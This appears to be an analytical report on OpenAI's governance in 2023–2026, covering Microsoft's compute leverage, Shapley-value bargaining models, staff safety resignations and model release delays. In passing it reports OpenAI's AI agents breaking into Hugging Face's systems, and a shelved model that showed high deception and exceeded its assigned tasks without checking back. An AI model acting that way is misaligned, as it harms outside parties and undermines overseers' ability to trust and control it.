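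### What Microsoft could have withheld in 2023

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, opened an investigation in December 2023 because it suspected that the crisis had given Microsoft control of OpenAI. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), describes the contracts then in force. Microsoft supplied all the computing power for OpenAI's research and products, and OpenAI had to run every model and service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers, which OpenAI had to buy. The agreement ran until 2030.

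Microsoft therefore probably had no right to switch off machines it had contracted to supply just because it disliked a dismissal. The CMA redacted many of the terms, so outsiders can't rule out a clause allowing this.

But Microsoft could lawfully have supplied only what it owed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity its machines could draw, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 gigawatts a year later. Without new machines, OpenAI would have had a third of that later capacity, and the exclusivity terms would have stopped it from buying the rest elsewhere. The actual loss would have been smaller, since Microsoft already owed OpenAI some of the new machines.

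Microsoft could have given Altman's new subsidiary any chips it had not promised to OpenAI. It also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included AGI. Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared: "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data" (Windows Central). He was trying to reassure customers, so he had reason to overstate Microsoft's rights, but OpenAI's directors could hardly have counted on his being wrong.

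The AGI exception gave the board a possible threat of its own. The board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have had no rights to that technology. In 2023 this threat gave the board little leverage, because nobody could seriously have argued that GPT-4 was AGI.

### How OpenAI gained other suppliers

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was replacing exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to ask Microsoft first for new capacity and could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft didn't want to supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. These changes allowed for Stargate, a data center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Microsoft remained the only cloud provider that could host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build on its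 models. DatacenterDynamics reported that Microsoft said this arrangement would last through 2030. Microsoft gave up the right after 15 months.

The change mattered to the CMA, which decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The regulator distinguishes the ability to influence a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals, from the ability to determine it. OpenAI first told the regulator that Microsoft couldn't materially influence its policy. It later complained about Microsoft's position in "five critical inputs" and gave examples, which the published decision omits, of how Microsoft had used that position. By then OpenAI had a reason to complain, because it wanted looser terms.

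The restructuring agreement of October 28, 2025 ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI (2025)). Microsoft may not have minded losing the right. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) points out that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending, far more than Microsoft would have wanted to finance. Days after the agreement, OpenAI signed its first large contract with Amazon.

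Amazon's second and larger deal, in February 2026, included rights to distribute an OpenAI product and so conflicted with what remained of Microsoft's exclusivity. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing it but didn't sue, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. On April 27 the two companies settled the matter with a new agreement, which OpenAI (2026) summarized:

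- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally have to appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the last of these as the concession made to end exclusivity. The two companies don't appear to have changed the terms since.

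OpenAI had signed $730.4 billion of computing contracts by November 2026, according to a tally in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The dates and some of the amounts below come from the trade publication Capacity and from The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

| Supplier | Contract value | Share of total | Timing |
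|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 41% | 2027 to 2031 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 34% | agreed October 2025 |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 19% | $38 billion over seven years, then $100 billion more over eight |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | 6% | CoreWeave's part runs through 2029 |

The tally leaves out Google, which agreed in mid-2025 to supply OpenAI for an undisclosed sum. It also leaves out data center leases, such as OpenAI's August lease of a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

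### How much Microsoft still supplies

These contracts mostly cover future years. OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its current computing among suppliers, but Microsoft's accounts allow a rough estimate. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter.

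Dividing one by the other overstates Microsoft's share, at 80%. Microsoft's annual figure for OpenAI includes revenue-share payments, and the quarterly one presumably does too. OpenAI's spending has also been growing, so it probably spent more in the third quarter than in the year's average quarter. If $2 billion of the $10 billion was revenue share and OpenAI spent between $12.5 billion and $15 billion that quarter, Microsoft received 53 to 64% of the computing budget. Its share of the computing power itself should be similar, unless its prices differ much from other suppliers'.

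Microsoft's share of OpenAI's computing power has therefore fallen from all of it to perhaps three-fifths, but the amount Microsoft supplies has grown. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW, and even half of that is nearly five times its total at the end of 2023. Oracle's contract is worth $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026, so Oracle could soon overtake Microsoft as the supplier whose loss would hurt OpenAI most.

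### What a second supplier is worth

The Shapley value is a way to divide a joint gain according to what each party adds. If the parties join one at a time, the value each one adds can depend on who has already joined. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of joining. Real negotiators may agree on a different split, but the Shapley value is a useful measure of bargaining strength.

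Suppose a lab with enough computing power is worth 1, and a lab or a supplier alone is worth nothing. With a single supplier, either the lab or the supplier can join first. Whoever joins second adds the full value of 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each of them half.

With two interchangeable suppliers, the lab and suppliers can arrive in six orders. In four of them, the lab arrives after at least one supplier and gets credit for the whole gain. In the other two, the lab arrives first and the next supplier gets the credit. The lab's share is therefore two-thirds, and each supplier's is one-sixth. But if the lab needs both suppliers, the last party to arrive always gets the credit, so each of the three gets one-third, and the lab is worse off than it was with one supplier.

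Most real cases lie in between. If one supplier alone can sustain a fraction v of the lab's value, the lab's share is (1 + v)/3 and each supplier's is (2 − v)/6.

| Suppliers (illustrative) | Lab's share | Each supplier's share | Value lost if one supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 | all |
| Two, interchangeable | 2/3 | 1/6 | none |
| Two, each able to sustain half the value | 1/2 | 1/4 | half |
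| Two, both essential | 1/3 | 1/3 | all |

A lab with two such suppliers gets a bigger share than it would with one only if v is above a half, meaning that it would keep more than half its value after losing either supplier. Even when v is lower, each supplier gets a smaller share than a sole supplier would, but the lab has two of them to satisfy.

### Whether OpenAI's suppliers are interchangeable

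OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia's chips, but it plans to buy 2 GW of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own chip, and has agreed to buy 6 GW of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Engineers have to adapt software written for one kind of chip before it runs well on another. This is usually easier for a finished model that is answering users than for a training run spread over a huge number of chips, so a second supplier protects ChatGPT better than it protects the next model.

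The largest training clusters also tie OpenAI to particular sites. At a campus under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by late 2028 the campus will have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, or roughly three times what all of OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If Oracle withdrew from a site like this, Microsoft could not take over a training run from there unless it had a comparable cluster idle.

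Spare capacity has been hard to find. Hourly prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and by September OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts (MW) because their largest projects were running late (Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). OpenAI would need 32 to 48 sites of that size to replace half of its end-2025 capacity.

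Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI signed a six-year contract with TensorWave in November for 457 MW of AMD-based capacity. TensorWave had 35 MW installed at the time and won't deliver any of OpenAI's capacity until 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).

Microsoft, however, has been giving up computing capacity it rented from Oracle (Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026)), which suggests it is not desperate for machines. But it may have found the capacity too expensive or the wrong kind.

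OpenAI's ability to replace one computing supplier with another depends mostly on how much time it has. In a crisis as short as the one in 2023, it could replace almost none of a lost supplier's machines. Over two or three years, it could move a large part of its work to other suppliers, so suppliers have lost more power in long negotiations than in emergencies.

Scarcity also makes a supplier's threat easier to believe, because the supplier could quickly rent the machines to someone else. Microsoft would still lose a great deal by cutting OpenAI off. It owns more than a fifth of OpenAI, which accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue (Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*) and owed it $6 billion at the end of June (Prior (2026), *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In early December, Microsoft's shares fell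 more than 3% on a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled below its target (International Business Times (2026), *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*). A threat to cut OpenAI off completely would be very hard to believe, but Microsoft would lose much less by refusing to add capacity.

### Whether the board or management gains

Shapley values can also show who benefits when Microsoft's power declines. Management sided with the staff in 2023, so the model can have three parties: the board, the staff and Microsoft. If the work needed all three, each would get a third of the value. But the staff could have moved to Microsoft and continued under its licence. If that would have kept 90% of the value, the board adds only the remaining 10%, and only when it joins last, as it does in a third of the possible joining orders. Its share is then about 3%, while the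 staff and Microsoft get about 48% each.

If there is a second supplier with machines as good as Microsoft's but no licence, the staff can't continue there without the board. Microsoft's share then drops to 23%, the board's rises to 12%, the staff's rises to 57%, and the new supplier gets 8%. The board and the staff each gain about eight percentage points, so the board is stronger than before, but the gap between them stays about the same.

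In practice, management probably gains more than the board. Executives choose the suppliers and negotiate the contracts, and part-time directors depend on them to explain the terms. The contracts also commit OpenAI to growth. A board that wanted to slow down would face a $60 billion annual bill from Oracle alone, and it might not be able to cancel the contract. AIStockWire found that neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether $688 billion of the $730.4 billion can be canceled.

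The board can also no longer end Microsoft's licence or OpenAI's revenue-share payments by declaring that the company has achieved AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's licence now covers models built after AGI. Since April 2026 OpenAI has owed the payments whatever its technology achieves.

The board benefits most clearly in a dispute like the one in 2023. If Microsoft sided with a dismissed chief executive and refused to supply more computing capacity, the directors could now lawfully buy it from Oracle or Amazon. They would be in a stronger position if they already knew which contracts they could expand and how soon.

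### Whether departing staff still have a home

Microsoft could still take in a team from OpenAI. Its licence is no longer exclusive, but it is just as useful to people who want to keep working on the same models. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft has rights to the models' weights and architecture and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. It also has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI's summary of the April agreement confirms the licence to models and products but does not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether those rights changed.

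In one respect, Microsoft is a better destination for departing OpenAI employees than it was. The October agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but limited the computing power it could use if it relied on OpenAI's technology to do so. Microsoft has since built up its own research. Its AI chief told staff in October 2026 that it had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026).

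That success gives Microsoft less reason to hire all of OpenAI's staff than it had in 2023, when it had no comparable team. Matching their equity would also cost far more now, and Microsoft would be taking the staff of a company that pays it $10 billion a quarter. If they were leaving anyway, Microsoft might still make an offer, but probably only to the people it most wanted.

Other labs have become better alternatives for researchers leaving OpenAI. Anthropic has $671.5 billion of computing contracts, by AIStockWire's count, and Google and Meta own large numbers of chips. None of them has a licence to OpenAI's models, but researchers who move there have less need for one than they would have had in 2023, when GPT-4 was ahead of its competitors. By April 2026, an analyst quoted by Foley thought Anthropic was arguably the industry leader.

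A few hundred senior researchers could therefore find well-equipped jobs within days, though probably at several companies rather than all together.

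## Safety resignations compared with a mass walkout

Many researchers have left OpenAI because they thought it took too little care over safety. Some were among the best-known people in their field, and several warned publicly about safety when they left, but none of these departures has visibly made the board reverse a decision. By contrast, in November 2023 the board reversed its decision to fire Sam Altman less than two days after the staff letter threatening a mass walkout came out.

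### What departing staff asked for and what changed

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led Superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left on friendly terms, but Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but the team got only 1 or 2%, according to New Yorker findings that Tech Brew summarizes. Leike did not publicly name any conditions for staying, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days of the resignations.

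Later that month the board created a safety committee that included Altman. He left it in September, when Zico Kolter became its chair. The resignations may have hastened both steps, but OpenAI announced the committee as it began training a new model, which could have been reason enough to create it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AGI had left. He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on those dangers.

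In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They asked AI companies to allow criticism from staff, set up an anonymous way to report dangers to boards and regulators, and not punish people who went public after anonymous reporting failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group made few specific allegations, and suggested that OpenAI's exit agreements might have kept them from saying more.

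In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to hear their argument that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Less than two weeks later, former employees joined lawyers and academics in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from taking control away from the nonprofit. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

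The attorneys general were already negotiating with OpenAI, so the letter was probably only partly responsible for the outcome. Still, its signatories got more of what they asked for than any other group of departing safety staff. They had appealed to officials who could block the plan without fear of losing employees.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing problems afterward "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). One of his examples was an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

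According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Robinson proposed that AI companies learn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Robinson also proposed that, before building much stronger models, they develop the science to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International).

### Why the 2023 letter had more leverage

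Six features separate the staff letter from these later protests.

| Feature | Staff letter, November 2023 | Departures and letters over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | about 97% of staff | usually one to about a dozen people |
| Timing | all at once, before most had left | spread over more than two years, mostly after leaving |
| Demand | the board resigns and Altman returns | often general, such as more care or more resources |
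| Employer | Microsoft offered to take everyone | separate jobs at rivals or nonprofits, or no job |
| Management's support | Mira Murati, whom the board had just replaced as interim chief executive, signed first | little for specific demands on OpenAI |
| Financial interest | success would protect staff equity | success could make staff equity less valuable |

An exit threat gives directors a chance to prevent a loss while they still can. Robinson had already resigned when his essay appeared, so OpenAI could not have kept him by accepting his proposals. After a resignation, the board has a reason to give way only if it expects more people to follow. A dozen departures would have been under 2% of a staff of 770, below even the 5% tipping point in the earlier model of a walkout.

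The 2023 letter also made demands that the directors could meet in one evening, and everyone could see whether they had. Robinson's proposals would take years, and outsiders would struggle to tell how seriously OpenAI was pursuing them. People who want "more care" may disagree about how much is enough, which makes it hard to agree on when to leave.

Executives' support made the 2023 letter safer to sign, but such support can also soften a demand. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to slow AI development. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. They included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. Altman did not sign, but he said OpenAI had helped shape the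 wording (Axios).

The petition's 394 signatures equal half of OpenAI's 2023 headcount, but they put almost no pressure on its board because the petition made its request to the government and contained no threat to leave. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), executives could easily back it because each lab feared falling behind if it slowed down alone, and the petition did not ask any of them to do that.

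Equity gives most employees a reason not to join a safety protest. But the employee in the earlier example, with $4 million in vested equity, $6 million unvested and no matching offer, gains on average by joining a threat to quit over a decision that would halve the company's value.

Suppose instead that staff demand a slowdown that would cut the company's value by 20%. In this case, an employee who stays silent loses nothing. One who joins loses $2 million if the demand succeeds and $6 million if it fails, or $4 million on average at even odds. Only someone who valued the slowdown at more than $4 million would join.

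Some people do accept such losses. Todor Markov, one of the twelve former employees in the court case, told Goldman that he could "lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. That makes his criticism more believable, though few employees will want to follow him if they could lose as much.

### How leaving one by one weakens those who stay

Suppose OpenAI would not release a model if 40 of its 50 safety researchers objected together. If 15 of the 50 resign separately over two years, the remaining 35 are too few even if they all object. OpenAI can hire replacements, but people who take the job knowing why others left may be less inclined to object. The first to resign are also likely to be those who care most, and they might have organized the others.

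The essayist Gwern argues that the departures and exit agreements of 2024 taught the remaining staff how risky speaking up could be. But by July 2026 some of them were publicly opposing the politics of OpenAI's president, so any such fear was not universal.

Management can also remove critics. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

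The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak had been the contact for METR, an outside evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had received the access for recruiting and had already asked IT to remove it.

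OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious, because Korbak and colleagues say nobody now knows where the limits are. They wrote to the board's safety committee, among others, asking for clear rules on working with outside experts and for OpenAI to keep its promises to let in auditors. OpenAI could dismiss three people without disrupting its research, but the board could hardly have dismissed the 750 who signed the letter in 2023.

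### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

The resignation that drew the most attention was Jacob Coxon's, from Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI and worked for four months on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. When he resigned on September 8, 2026, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

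*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, against 6 million for Leike's in 2024. Paddo, a software blogger, attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who stayed in his job leading alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

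Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but his published plan for pacing AI development did not include halting training. Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "changed nothing".

Coxon's warning may have had some effect at OpenAI, though. Four days later, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. He also cited safety when he ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. The Hugging Face incident had already put OpenAI under pressure, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Coxon.

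A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to quit. He grants that insiders have information and resources the public lacks, but argues that their work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

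Bengio also offered safety researchers somewhere to go. The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. At an assumed $300,000 per researcher per year, $200 million would pay about 220 people for three years and leave nothing for computing. LawZero could take in a safety team from OpenAI, but it could not hire all of OpenAI's staff, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023.

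Korbak and colleagues published their letter on the same day as Bengio's appeal and gave nearly the opposite advice. They urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", arguing that the people who work on safety see the risks before anyone else. In September, for example, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in the company's own alignment tests, according to Reuters, and people inside the company have to run such tests.

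The case for leaving seems stronger for people who make models more capable than for those who test them for safety. If a pretraining researcher such as Coxon quits, the next model may arrive slightly later, but if a safety tester quits, it may arrive on time with less testing. Bengio would probably reply that the testers' presence makes an unsafe company look responsible. That may be true, but their leaving could help only if other people noticed it.

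### What employees achieved without leaving

OpenAI's staff had more visible success in a 2026 political dispute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favor strict AI regulation, and had paid half of it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that at a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about OpenAI's links to the group.

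On June 1 OpenAI published a statement saying that it did not direct the group and that no outside political organization spoke for it. Employees had complained about OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Around the start of June, OpenAI dropped that support and endorsed a much stricter bill.

The statement didn't end the dispute. Transformer found that it left out Lehane's role in setting up the group. The head of an affiliated organization had also described OpenAI as one of his four funders, which OpenAI and Leading the Future deny. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival political fund by July.

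At the end of September the New York Times reported that Brockman would not pay the rest of his pledge (Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal messages and credited the staff. Brockman had also faced intense criticism from outside the company, so "forced" may be too strong. But he was by then running OpenAI's daily operations, so the employees had influenced one of the most powerful people there, apparently without threatening to resign.

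Google's employees had used similar methods in 2018. About 4,000 of them, under 5% of the staff, signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Other companies took over the work. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

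Employees who organize across companies can make it harder for a competitor to step in. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint petition against using their AI for mass surveillance or weapons that kill without human oversight (Lee 2026).

In these cases, employees who stayed got results faster than those who left, but they also asked for less. Brockman saved $25 million by giving in, and Maven was a small contract for Google. Leike wanted OpenAI to keep its promise of computing power, and a fifth of its planned 2026 computing budget would be $10 billion. Nobody has shown that employees who stay can win a concession of that size.

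Complaints from current staff also carry weight partly because those staff might leave. OpenAI's researchers could easily find work at Anthropic or Google, and Brockman knew that. Earlier resignations may have helped the employees who stayed by showing executives that people sometimes quit over safety.

### The slow effects of resigning

Resignations can also have an effect over years, through people other than the directors. The clearest case is the April 2025 open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring. The former employees who signed it helped keep the nonprofit in charge. They may have protected the board's formal control better than they could have while still at OpenAI, where they might have lost their jobs for campaigning against the restructuring.

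In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which protects employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. The "right to warn" letter had asked for much of this 15 months earlier. Legislators were already considering such protections when the letter came out, so the letter probably helped their effort but didn't start it.

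A former employee can come back with more authority. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research, left in 2021. In September 2026 he joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. On joining, he warned of a serious risk that AI could escape human control in the very near future, and Robinson quoted him in his essay.

The effect on recruitment looks weaker. Korbak, Wang and Balesni all joined or rejoined OpenAI after the departures of 2024, so the company could still attract experienced safety researchers. The effect through rival labs is harder to judge, because each safety researcher who joins a rival may make that lab more careful and also help it compete. Leike strengthened a company with a more cautious reputation when he went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded partly over safety. But Coxon complained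 that Anthropic's people race because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

### What a safety walkout would need

A safety walkout could have as much leverage as the 2023 letter with less than 97% of the staff, but it would have to include people who train OpenAI's models, because the company could keep building new ones for some time without its safety researchers. The participants would need to make the threat before resigning and agree on one demand that the board could meet within days, such as holding back a particular model until outside evaluators had tested it.

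A walkout threat could start with the 394 people who signed the pacing petition. If even 100 of them trained models and threatened to leave over a release, the directors would have to take the threat seriously. Support from Pachocki would make it far more credible, since he was among the first to resign in 2023.

Employees who resigned together over safety would struggle to find one employer for all of them. Anthropic or Google could afford to hire them, but they would then be speeding up another lab. A nonprofit would suit their aims better, but it could not give hundreds of people enough chips. In the earlier model, directors can accept even a walkout they know will happen if the staff move to a developer the directors trust, because the mission loses little. Such a move might therefore put less pressure on safety-minded directors than on executives worried about revenue.

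A threat of safety resignations could strengthen a board that wanted to be cautious. In the earlier example, the directors would have gained 20 by holding firm but expected to lose 45 from a walkout, so they gave way. Suppose that giving way would now make safety-minded staff leave, for an expected loss of 30. Holding firm is worth 20 − 45, or −25, while giving way is worth −30, so the board holds firm. The directors had no such group on their side in November 2023.

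The same staff could constrain a safety-minded board that disagreed with them. Directors might conclude, after a proper review, that a model was safe to release, or that the mission would suffer if OpenAI fell far behind less careful competitors. If hundreds of researchers threatened to leave anyway, the board would face the same kind of pressure as in 2023, though for a different cause. The staff could mean well and still be wrong, and the directors might have information the researchers lacked.

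Gradual resignations weaken such a board in another way, because its part-time directors rely on safety staff for information that management may not give them. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, if candid safety staff raise the directors' chance of finding out which option is best from 25% to 50%, the share of cases that management effectively decides falls from 60% to 40%. That share rises again if those staff leave and nobody equally candid replaces them.

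## Which board decisions a threat to leave can stop

OpenAI's staff have forced the board to reverse one decision, the dismissal of a popular chief executive. Most other decisions hurt fewer people, or hurt them more slowly, and give them no leader to follow to another company. Directors can therefore stick to those decisions more easily.

The table compares five decisions. OpenAI's board is not known to have refused a funding round or ordered a long halt to development, so the entries for those two are predictions.

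| Decision | Who loses | Who could leave together | How fast | Could the board wait them out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | Staff and investors who trust the chief executive | Most of the staff, behind the dismissed leader | Days | Only with a trusted successor and enough senior researchers |
| Delaying a model | The teams that built it or planned to sell it | Perhaps one research team | Weeks | Usually, since the delay would probably end first |
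| Refusing a funding round | Existing shareholders and teams that need more chips | Few people at first | Months | While the cash lasts |
| Postponing a listing | Shareholders who want to sell | Few people, if staff can sell some other way | Months | Probably for a year or more |
| Halting development | Researchers who train models, and investors | Researchers, to labs that are still training | Weeks for the first, a year or more for many | For a short halt, but probably not a long one |

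In the earlier equity example, an employee with $10 million in equity gained by joining a threat to quit, if the threat had even odds of success, only when the board's decision would cut the company's value by more than 37.5%. A dismissal that might ruin the company could pass that threshold. But if a listing slips by a year, and the employee values money a year away at 10% less than cash today, the delay costs them only $1 million of the $10 million, far too little to justify the risk of joining.

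A matching job offer would remove the risk of leaving. But Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees in 2023 because Altman was suddenly available and his team wanted to follow him. If OpenAI delayed selling shares to the public, no company would have the same opportunity to recruit them.

### Delayed models

OpenAI held back two models in 2026, and nobody is known to have resigned in protest. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-seven days later, on September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra.

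The second model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026)). Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing (CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026)).

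No investor is known to have pulled out over the decision either. OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, so dropping the next version probably did the company little harm.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about the board, because management made the decision. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, the chief executive or a designee makes that choice. When Altman delays a model, employees who disagree have no obvious leader to follow out of the company. A delay the board imposed against his wishes would be a much better test.

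Zico Kolter's safety committee can halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

The committee has therefore used its power, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed or for how long. It may also have asked only for delays it expected management to accept, so a lack of recorded pushback could mean that the committee is strong or just that it is cautious.

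### Listings and funding rounds

Altman also postponed the stock market listing himself, and again no resignations followed. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner. Altman ruled out 2026 the next month, but a 2027 listing was still possible. Staff had just sold about $7 billion of shares back to the company, which must have made waiting easier.

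If the board refused a funding round, OpenAI would run into trouble only as its cash ran low. Lévesque argues that AI companies with very different legal structures all end up favoring financial interests, partly because they constantly need capital. Without new money, the board would eventually have to cut the company's plans, and researchers who could not get enough chips would start looking for other jobs. The directors could avoid most of this by refusing one investor's terms and taking money from another, if one was willing to invest.

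### Halting development

OpenAI came closest to halting development in August 2026, when it paused training for two weeks to strengthen its security. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune (2026). Not For Private Gain reports that many jobs were still on hold when OpenAI announced the changes on August 18, and that the largest training run restarted ten days later.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. They add an average of 20% to the computing that parts of training require. On the same chips, that would add about two weeks to an affected job that used to take 70 days, which is as much time as OpenAI lost to the pause. Longer jobs would be delayed more.

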